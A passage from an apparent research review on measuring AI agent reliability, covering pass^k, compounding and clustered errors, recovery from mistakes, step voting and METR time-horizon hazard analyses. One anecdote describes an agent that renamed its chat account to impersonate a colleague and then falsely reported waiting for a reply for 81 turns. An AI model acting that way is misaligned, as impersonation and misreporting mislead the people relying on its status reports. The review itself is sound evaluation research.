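The formulas for pass^k assume that runs of a task are independent, each with the same probability *p* of success. Runs that share a server, a website or a database can break this assumption. Suppose a task depends on a website that works on 80 percent of days, and the agent always succeeds when the site is up. If researchers do all their runs on one day, the runs will all succeed or all fail, and the estimate of pass^8 will average 80 percent. If a customer uses the agent on eight different days, the chance that it succeeds every time is 17 percent.

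Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. When they made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, Claude's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's fell from 45.4 to 41.6 percent, which was not a statistically significant change, and Kimi's stayed almost the same. Tests that repeat a task in an identical environment may therefore overstate how reliable some agents are in ordinary use.

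Researchers can prevent some kinds of dependence. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt so that one run cannot affect another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as running out of credit. Excluding them measures the agent more fairly, but a customer would experience those failures too. Milletarì and Kundu leave the statistics of dependent runs for future work.

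Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between runs probably came from the customer. Pass^k then measures how well the agent copes with different versions of the same conversation, as they intended. But it also counts failures that the agent could not have avoided. Errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions caused four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs that the researchers examined.

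If a task's answer key is wrong, a correct agent fails every run, which lowers pass^k by the same amount at every *k* and looks like a consistent weakness in the agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

### What pass^k cannot tell us

A pass^k score means little unless *k* is reported. As *k* grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails, but a limited number of runs cannot show which tasks those are. An agent that succeeds at a task 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row, but only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5 percent is therefore not a firm basis for predicting its pass^100.

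Small benchmarks can also make differences in pass^k look more important than they are. On *BizAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash both have a pass@1 of 43.3 percent, but their pass^3 scores are 26.0 and 22.0 percent. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the gap is only two tasks.

Pass^k also treats all failures alike, so nearly finished code counts the same as useless code. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 83 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's runs earned at least 40 percent of the available credit, but only 26.6 percent earned all of it. In customer service, passing a difficult request to a human counts the same as refunding the wrong account.

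The harmful failures can be hard to spot. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the database, so neither the tool calls nor the agent's final message showed that anything was wrong. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of rule violations separately. In their τ-bench tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, and the most severe violations were rare.

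## Whether one error makes the next more likely

Pass^k treats each run as a single success or failure, but a mistake at one step of a run may make later mistakes more likely. To tell whether it does, we need to compare how often long runs fail with how often they would fail if errors at different steps were independent.

### The baseline of independent steps

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is:

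$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that with *p* at 0.99, this chance drops below one half at 69 steps. The formula also gives the number of steps at which the chance has fallen to a chosen level *s*:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to show that small gains in accuracy can allow much longer tasks. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from about 69 steps to 138, and raising it to 0.999 extends that length to 693.

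Using *p*^n to predict success rests on four premises, and real agents can violate each of them:

- Every step is necessary. If an agent can get some steps wrong and still finish the task, it will succeed more often than *p*^n predicts.
- The agent never recovers from an error. If it sometimes does, it will again succeed more often than predicted.
- The error rate is constant. If the rate rises during a run, a forecast based on early steps will be too optimistic. Unevenness alone matters little. An agent that alternates between 98 and 100 percent accuracy completes 100 steps without an error 36.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.6 percent at a steady 99 percent.
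- Errors are independent. If they cluster, error-free runs are more common than *p*^n predicts from the average error rate, because the same number of errors falls in fewer runs.

*p*^n is the share of runs with no errors, so nothing that happens after the first error can change it. Errors that cause more errors can still make more runs fail, because an agent that could have recovered from one mistake may be unable to recover after a second or third.

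Wang and colleagues give a more general formula that does not need a constant rate or independence:

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hazard, the probability of failing at step *t* given no failure so far. If "failure" means a mistake the agent can no longer repair, the hazard can depend on earlier, smaller mistakes.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

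In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed mathematically that the program's errors can compound, so that its total error grows with the square of the task's length. One of the paper's test cases was a racing game. An expert driver stays on the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back onto it. If the program makes one bad turn and leaves the track, it has little to copy and may keep making mistakes for the rest of the race.

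Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

$J(\pi^*)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected total costs of the expert and the program over *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The program's error rate, ε, is measured in the situations that the expert encounters. The program can make its first mistake at any of the *T* steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to *T* steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the excess cost is at most 1 over 100 steps and at most 100 over 1,000 steps. If each error affected only the step it occurred on, the excess would be at most 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

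Quadratic growth is the worst case, which some tasks reach but many do not. If a wrong action adds at most *u* to the later loss, and ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself gets into, then over *T* steps the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *uTε*. When the expert could recover from a wrong action within a few steps, *u* is small and the excess grows only in proportion to the task's length.

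Ross and colleagues therefore developed DAgger, which lets the program act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the program reaches, including those its mistakes lead to, and adds the answers to the training data. Later theoretical work showed that training only on recordings of the expert can also keep errors from growing quadratically with the length of the run under some conditions, including a limit on the total penalty for a run.

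Language models first learn by imitation, predicting text that people wrote. Developers then often train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts. This second stage exposes the model to the consequences of its own errors, much as DAgger does. The theory gives a reason to expect errors to compound in models trained only by imitation, and to compound less after reinforcement learning, but it cannot predict how large the effect is in any particular agent.

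### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of earlier errors by inserting errors into the model's history. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and models were almost perfect at the lookups and the additions when they did either alone.

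A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count again.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in the first test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would get through 15 turns without an error in 86 percent of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

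As such a run goes on, the history gets longer and contains more of the model's own errors. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories of equal length in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Differences in accuracy between these histories therefore came from the errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history had no errors, which is an effect of length. Adding errors lowered their accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

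Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones over long histories, but no better at handling errors in them. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors no longer made later ones more likely, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their earlier answers when working out new ones.

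Other remedies had mixed results. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but this only works when those turns contain everything it needs. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped Gemma 3 at first, but also made it fill its context window sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is strong evidence that errors in the history can cause new ones. How much this effect matters for current agents is less clear, because most of them use reasoning models, and the experiment tested only one family of those, on a task with no tools and no lasting environment. A model that reasons afresh at each step may ignore its old answers, but it still has to work with the files and databases that its earlier actions changed.

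Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Many of these agents repeated the same unsuccessful action. A bad plan or a tool that kept failing could also cause this repetition, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Clusters of errors in real runs

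Errors also cluster in the work of agents that use tools. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (September 2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues analysed 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. The agents ran on several model families, including Claude, GPT and Qwen. They counted a step as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. The software engineering and computer use trajectories had labels for every step.

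The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Implied share of wrong steps in a long run | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Implied average length of a streak of errors | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |

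The software engineering runs averaged 28 steps. At the rates in the table, an agent that starts well has a 43 percent chance of completing 28 steps without an error. If the same 4.8 percent of steps were wrong but errors were independent, the chance would be 25 percent. Clustering therefore leaves more runs free of errors but puts more errors in the runs that have any.

Rahman and colleagues interpret these figures as errors spreading from one step to the next. But nobody assigned the errors at random, and differences in difficulty between runs could explain some of the gap. Suppose agents get 30 percent of steps wrong in one run out of ten, because the task is hard for them, and 2 percent wrong in the others. Even if errors within each run were independent, the pooled data would show an error rate of 19.5 percent after a wrong step and 4.1 percent after a right one, because most wrong steps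 would come from the hard runs.

Differences in task difficulty could account for the whole gap in software engineering. Independent errors would produce both published rates if 4.4 percent of runs had an error rate of 66 percent and the rest had a rate of 2 percent. Real tasks probably do not divide so sharply, but the two published rates alone are not enough to rule out difficulty as the full explanation.

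The way people count errors also affects whether one seems to make the next more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An annotator could count the waiting as part of one mistake or as dozens of new ones, and the second count would make errors seem much more likely to follow other errors.

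Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes some of these problems. *Capable but Unreliable*, cited by Wang and colleagues, reports such a comparison. With the same model, an agent that had just departed from the standard sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next call. This is better evidence that one departure leads to another, but a departure is not always an error, and a task can have a difficult stretch where many runs go wrong several times in a row. To rule out the effect of a difficult stretch, researchers would have to compare runs at the same point in the task with and without the earlier error.

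### Old errors that look like new ones

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports that agents become less accurate as a run goes on. Across 10,664 trajectories on artificial tasks, average accuracy per step in the longer runs fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. All nine models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.2 1B, were old or small by late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

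The decline is also hard to interpret, because later steps built on earlier ones. In one task, the model repeatedly edited a short text, and one wrong edit made every later version wrong. Accuracy can then fall even if the model makes new mistakes no more often. For example, if an agent has a constant 3 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and never repairs one, its accuracy averages 85 percent over the first ten steps and 46 percent over steps 21 to 30. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each addition separately from the previous total.

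Mittal's forecasts don't match the formula they are based on. Mittal reports that, with an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, the formula for independent steps predicts 42 percent success on tasks of 8 steps and 24 percent on tasks of 100 steps. But 0.61⁸ is only 2 percent, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The published forecasts would require an accuracy of about 0.90 per step for the shorter tasks and 0.986 for the longer ones.

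Mittal may have calculated a forecast for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. A few nearly perfect combinations would keep that average high even for very long tasks, for the same reason that pass^k is usually higher than pass@1 raised to the power *k*. If Mittal did average this way, the forecasts describe a mixture of easy and hard cases, and an agent with a single accuracy of 0.61 would not match them.

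Another of Mittal's tasks gives better evidence of a rising error rate. The agent followed a hidden chain of links, using a tool to look up each one. The last column below shows the square of the success rate for 8 links, which is what a constant error rate would predict for 16 links.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Prediction for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
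| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

All three models did worse on the longest chains than a constant error rate would predict. However, the percentages are consistent with only about 15 attempts per entry, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 7 percent on 4-link chains to 33 percent on 16-link chains. The decline also cannot show whether earlier errors or the growing history made the later steps harder.

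Mittal shortened the history in some runs to try to separate the effect of its length from the effect of the number of steps. In those runs, success fell faster as tasks got longer, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter history helped. Shortening the history can remove useful information as well as old mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, the model needed only its latest total, so it lost little useful information.

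### Noticing an error and repairing it

Clusters of mistakes would matter much less if agents reliably repaired them. In the trajectories that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs in which they had made a first mistake. They never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5 percent of those runs. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

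An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without repairing the damage. In software engineering and computer use, 84.1 percent of failed runs ended on a step that was correct on its own. The coding agents that inherited their own incomplete fixes had the same problem, because sensible work on a later bug did not complete the earlier fix.

Wang and colleagues studied how errors persist in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault that led to the failure came at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72 percent), evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Even when an agent or tool flagged a problem, the response never fully removed the error. Agents typically changed their next action but kept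 the false belief behind the error.

A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues had not yet checked how well it agreed with human annotators on the same questions. In runs where a human had previously labeled the first fault, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59 percent of the time. The sample also contains only failed runs. It excludes any runs that succeeded because the agent acted on contrary evidence, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

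To show why recovery matters, Wang and colleagues describe a run as clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has probability *q* of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has probability *r* of becoming clean again and probability *b* of failing for good. They set *q* to 0.03 and *b* to 0.05. The table extends their calculation to more values of *r*.

| Chance of recovery per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
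|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 73% |

Even a small chance of recovery makes a large difference. A 5 percent chance of recovery at each step raises the share of runs that have not failed from 11 to 31 percent, as much as halving the rate of new errors would without any recovery. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured *q*, *r* and *b* for a real agent in this way.

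### Taking over a run that has gone wrong

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents recover from mistakes by returning them to their own failed runs. Six agents had worked on long office and shopping tasks on a simulated desktop. The researchers found the mistake that led to each failure, corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, and restored the computer to its state between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake. The agent then continued from there with its old history, for up to 100 more steps, without being told that anything was wrong.

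No agent recognised more than 44.0 percent of its mistakes at any of the six restart points. GPT-5.5 had the best completion result, finishing 25.5 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Recognising the mistake helped only a little. Averaged across the agents, runs succeeded 15.6 percent of the time when the agent recognised the mistake and 12.2 percent when it did not. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged data unrepaired or repaired only part of it.

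Many of the mistakes were hard to see. The median delay before a mistake became evident was 17 steps, and 60 percent of the mistakes that became evident did so only at the final step.

These low success rates reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the harm done by the mistakes, because the agents had already failed these tasks. A fairer comparison would also restart each agent on the same task from just before its mistake. Recovery did not become steadily harder as agents built on their mistakes. GPT-5.5 completed 20.1 percent of tasks when it took over immediately, 25.5 percent after 20 steps and 18.9 percent after 25. However, the later restart points included fewer cases, so the mix of tasks also changed.

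Training on mistakes improved recovery, as imitation learning theory would suggest. Hu and colleagues collected 8,577 examples in which an agent made a mistake and a model then completed the task from that point. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these examples, and the share of its own mistakes that it recognised rose from 19.9 to 35.2 percent. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks raised it to only 23.6 percent. Full recovery remained rare. The trained model completed 4.7 percent of tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake, up from 1.2 percent before training, and none when it took over 20 or more steps later.

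### Going back to before the error

An agent that cannot repair a mistake might do better to return to an earlier point. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with EvoCUA-32B on OSWorld tasks the agent had failed. A language model identified the step where each run first went wrong. The agent then tried again from the beginning, from one step before the error, from a randomly chosen earlier step, or from a step a language model recommended.

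Bang and colleagues compared resuming partway through a run with starting again. Every way of resuming worked better, though the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew. Resuming just before the error keeps the agent's useful work and removes the mistake from both the history and the environment. But the comparison did not include agents that carried on from the error, so it does not show how much the error itself reduced the chance of success.

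Returning an agent to an earlier point also works only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before its first fault would have been enough to fix 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

### Voting at every step

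Engineers can also try to stop errors before they enter the history. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a task into single steps and had a language model answer each one several times. The system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a million-step run with no observed errors.

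A standard result about random walks shows why this works. Suppose each vote is independent and right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability:

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. If the system instead samples answers at each step until one leads by 8 votes, it has at least a 90 percent chance of completing them all without an error, using about 10 answers per step. For a thousand steps, a lead of 5 votes is enough. Meyerson and colleagues found that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

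Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it. They had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn of the adding task several times and took the most common answer, but this improved accuracy only slightly. One likely reason is that every vote came from the same model reading the same history, so an earlier error could lead many of the votes to the same wrong answer.

The method therefore needs a task that engineers can divide into small steps, and a model that usually gets each step right. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, requiring the winning answer to lead by 4 votes lowers the chance of getting the step right to 16 percent.

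## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about errors within a task

Labelling every step of a run is slow, so researchers have also tried to use final outcomes alone to infer how errors build up. They compare how often an agent succeeds on short and long tasks, though the results are harder to interpret than they look. If success falls faster with length than a constant error rate predicts, errors may be causing further errors, and if it falls more slowly, agents may become less likely to fail as they go on.

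### The time horizon

Most of this work uses data from METR, a research non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's human time. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

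For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, *S*, on a task with human time *t*:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the agent's time horizon, the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Tasks that agents completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time.

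Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the same work several times faster. It also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the task collection has too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of newer models are getting harder to measure. The analyses below therefore cover agents released up to early 2026.

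### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, read METR's curve as a survival curve. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord treated human time as the clock and proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every human minute of a task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life:

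$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is the formula for independent steps, *p*^n, with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a human one day has a 25 percent chance of completing one that takes two days.

The model also predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter, and called for a formal comparison.

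People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have given 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, which comes from halving the rate each time the length doubles instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might simply combine people of different ability.

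### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. The table shows what different values of κ would mean for agents with the same 50 percent horizon.

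| κ | Success at a quarter of the horizon | At the horizon | At twice the horizon | At four times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (people) | 66% | 50% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 92% | 50% | 14% | 0.4% |

Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because every model had a κ below 1. On this view, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute, the opposite of what compounding errors would produce. Compared with a constant hazard at the same horizon, a declining hazard implies a higher success rate on very long tasks, but it shortens the tasks an agent can complete with high reliability. An agent with a four-hour horizon would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 3.5 minutes if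 its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about 12 seconds if κ were 0.6.

The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. Ord points out that the two curves agree in the middle but give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of about 20. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A version of its own curve with the same steepness for every agent did best, and several others, including the Weibull, were close behind.

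The steepness of the curve also depends heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall as a task goes on.

### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

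Even a better-fitting curve would only compare short tasks with different, longer ones. Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so nobody has observed the hazard falling during a task.

Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per minute, and the other half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.01 per minute.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success |
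|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 90% | 64% |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 82% | 48% |
| 40 minutes | 2% | 67% | 34% |

Overall success falls to 64 percent over the first ten minutes and to 48 percent over the next ten. Because 48 is 75 percent of 64, the second ten minutes look safer than the first, although no task's hazard has changed. Hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so by ten minutes 71 percent of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, which lowers the average hazard.

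Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any curve of METR's form with β at or below 1, and any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from a mixture of tasks whose hazards all rise. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's estimates for the leading models.

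A curve is ambiguous in this sense when β in METR's formula is at or below 1, which happens exactly when the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, so their curves are ambiguous. More data of the same kind would make the curves more precise but would not resolve the ambiguity.

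### What a second run adds

Repeating the same task gives information that the curve lacks. In the example above, two runs of a ten-minute task both succeed 14 percent of the time for hard tasks and 82 percent for easy ones, or 48 percent overall. One run of a twenty-minute task also succeeds 48 percent of the time, because with a constant hazard, two runs of ten minutes carry the same total risk as one run of twenty. This is true for each task separately, so it is true for any mixture of them.

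Now suppose instead that all tasks of a given length are equally hard and that the hazard really does fall during each one, with the same overall success rates of 64 percent at ten minutes and 48 percent at twenty. Two runs of a ten-minute task would both succeed about 41 percent of the time (0.64 squared). One twenty-minute run succeeds more often than that because a run that has lasted ten minutes is less likely to fail in the next ten than a new run is. If the hazard rose within tasks, two ten-minute runs would both succeed more often than one twenty-minute run.

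Zhao turns this comparison into a measurement. Let *S*(*t*) be the single-run curve and pass^2(*t*) the chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed. The shift θ says how much longer a task must be for one run to be as risky as two runs of the original:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}2(t) = S(2^{\theta}\, t)$$

This follows from the total hazard *H*, which is the hazard added up over the whole length of a task. One run succeeds with probability $e^{-H}$, and two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2H}$. Two runs are therefore as likely to both succeed as one run of a task with twice the total hazard. If the hazard is constant, that task is twice as long, and θ is 1. If the hazard rises during the task, the total doubles before the length does, so θ is below 1. If the hazard falls, the length must more than double before the total doubles, so θ is above 1. When each task's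 hazard follows the Weibull form, θ is the same at every length.

Zhao illustrates this with a single curve (β of 0.8) that a falling, constant or rising hazard could produce. At its 50 percent horizon, an agent would succeed in both of two runs 33 percent of the time if the hazard were falling, 36 percent if it were constant and 43 percent if it were rising.

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which lie around GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task had a 50 percent chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42 percent of the time, averaged over all the tasks, compared with 25 percent if every task had that same chance.

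*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, every run succeeded or every run failed. If tasks of equal length were equally hard and runs were independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured agreement across four runs. By Zhao's account, the horizon at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all four was shorter than its ordinary horizon by an average factor across models of 2.33 in METR's older data and 2.39 in the newer data. With a constant hazard, four runs would carry the same risk as one run of a task four times as long, so the horizon would be four times shorter. The smaller ratios correspond to θ values of about 0.61 and 0.63, which would mean a rising hazard. Merlet Echavarría interprets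 the ratios as a gap in reliability and does not use them to study what happens within a task.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao estimated θ from the two sets of individual runs METR has published. The older release covers 170 tasks and the newer one 228. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so results from the newer release are not an independent check on those from the older one. Zhao counted a model as frontier if its 50 percent horizon was at least 100 minutes, which gave five models in the older release and ten in the newer one.

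In more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95 percent interval for θ lay entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore give no sign that the hazard falls within tasks, but many of the intervals were too wide to rule out a fall.

For frontier models, many of the intervals lay entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard:

| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
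| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | too little data | 0 of 6 |

Estimates for single models can be far from 1. For GPT-5 in the older release, θ was 0.27, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.48. GPT-5 was therefore about as likely to succeed twice on a task of a given length as to succeed once on a task only 21 percent longer. With a constant hazard, the longer task would have been twice as long.

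For o3 and GPT-5 in the older release, single runs were enough to reach this result, because their single-run curves were already slightly too steep (β above 1) to come from a mixture of constant hazards. The repeated runs add most for the other three frontier models in that release and for nearly all the models in the newer one.

### What the estimates take for granted

Runs started together may not be independent. If they share a server problem, for example, the estimate of θ comes out too low. For the second row of the table, Zhao therefore grouped runs by starting time and compared only runs from different groups. In the newer release, all five models with enough such runs still had estimates below 1, but the intervals for Claude 4 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 extended above 1.

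Comparing batches does not remove faults that last across batches. Zhao's test for extra agreement within a batch was also weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5 to 13 percent of the time. Raising the frontier estimates to 1 would take an extra correlation of at least 0.26 in the newer release and 0.57 in the older one. For the older release's frontier models, the test could not rule out even a correlation of 0.57.

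The method also assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty per minute of human time. The way METR obtained its human times threatens this assumption more than the others. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 percent of the tasks in the newer release rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. Short and long tasks therefore differ in how METR timed them as well as in length.

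Across all 20 models in the newer release, the median θ was 0.66 with every task included and 0.78 with only the tasks with measured times. It was 0.98 for the 13 models that Zhao could analyse using only tasks with estimated times. Dropping tasks widens the intervals, so the zero out of ten in the table partly reflects a loss of data. But the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard, and Zhao could not establish why.

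Errors in the human times could instead hide a rising hazard. METR found that about 80 percent of its time estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. If the recorded times scatter at random around the true ones, Zhao's estimates of θ are too high, and the real values are further below 1. Other kinds of error would leave the estimates of θ unchanged, and the data do not show which kind METR's times contain.

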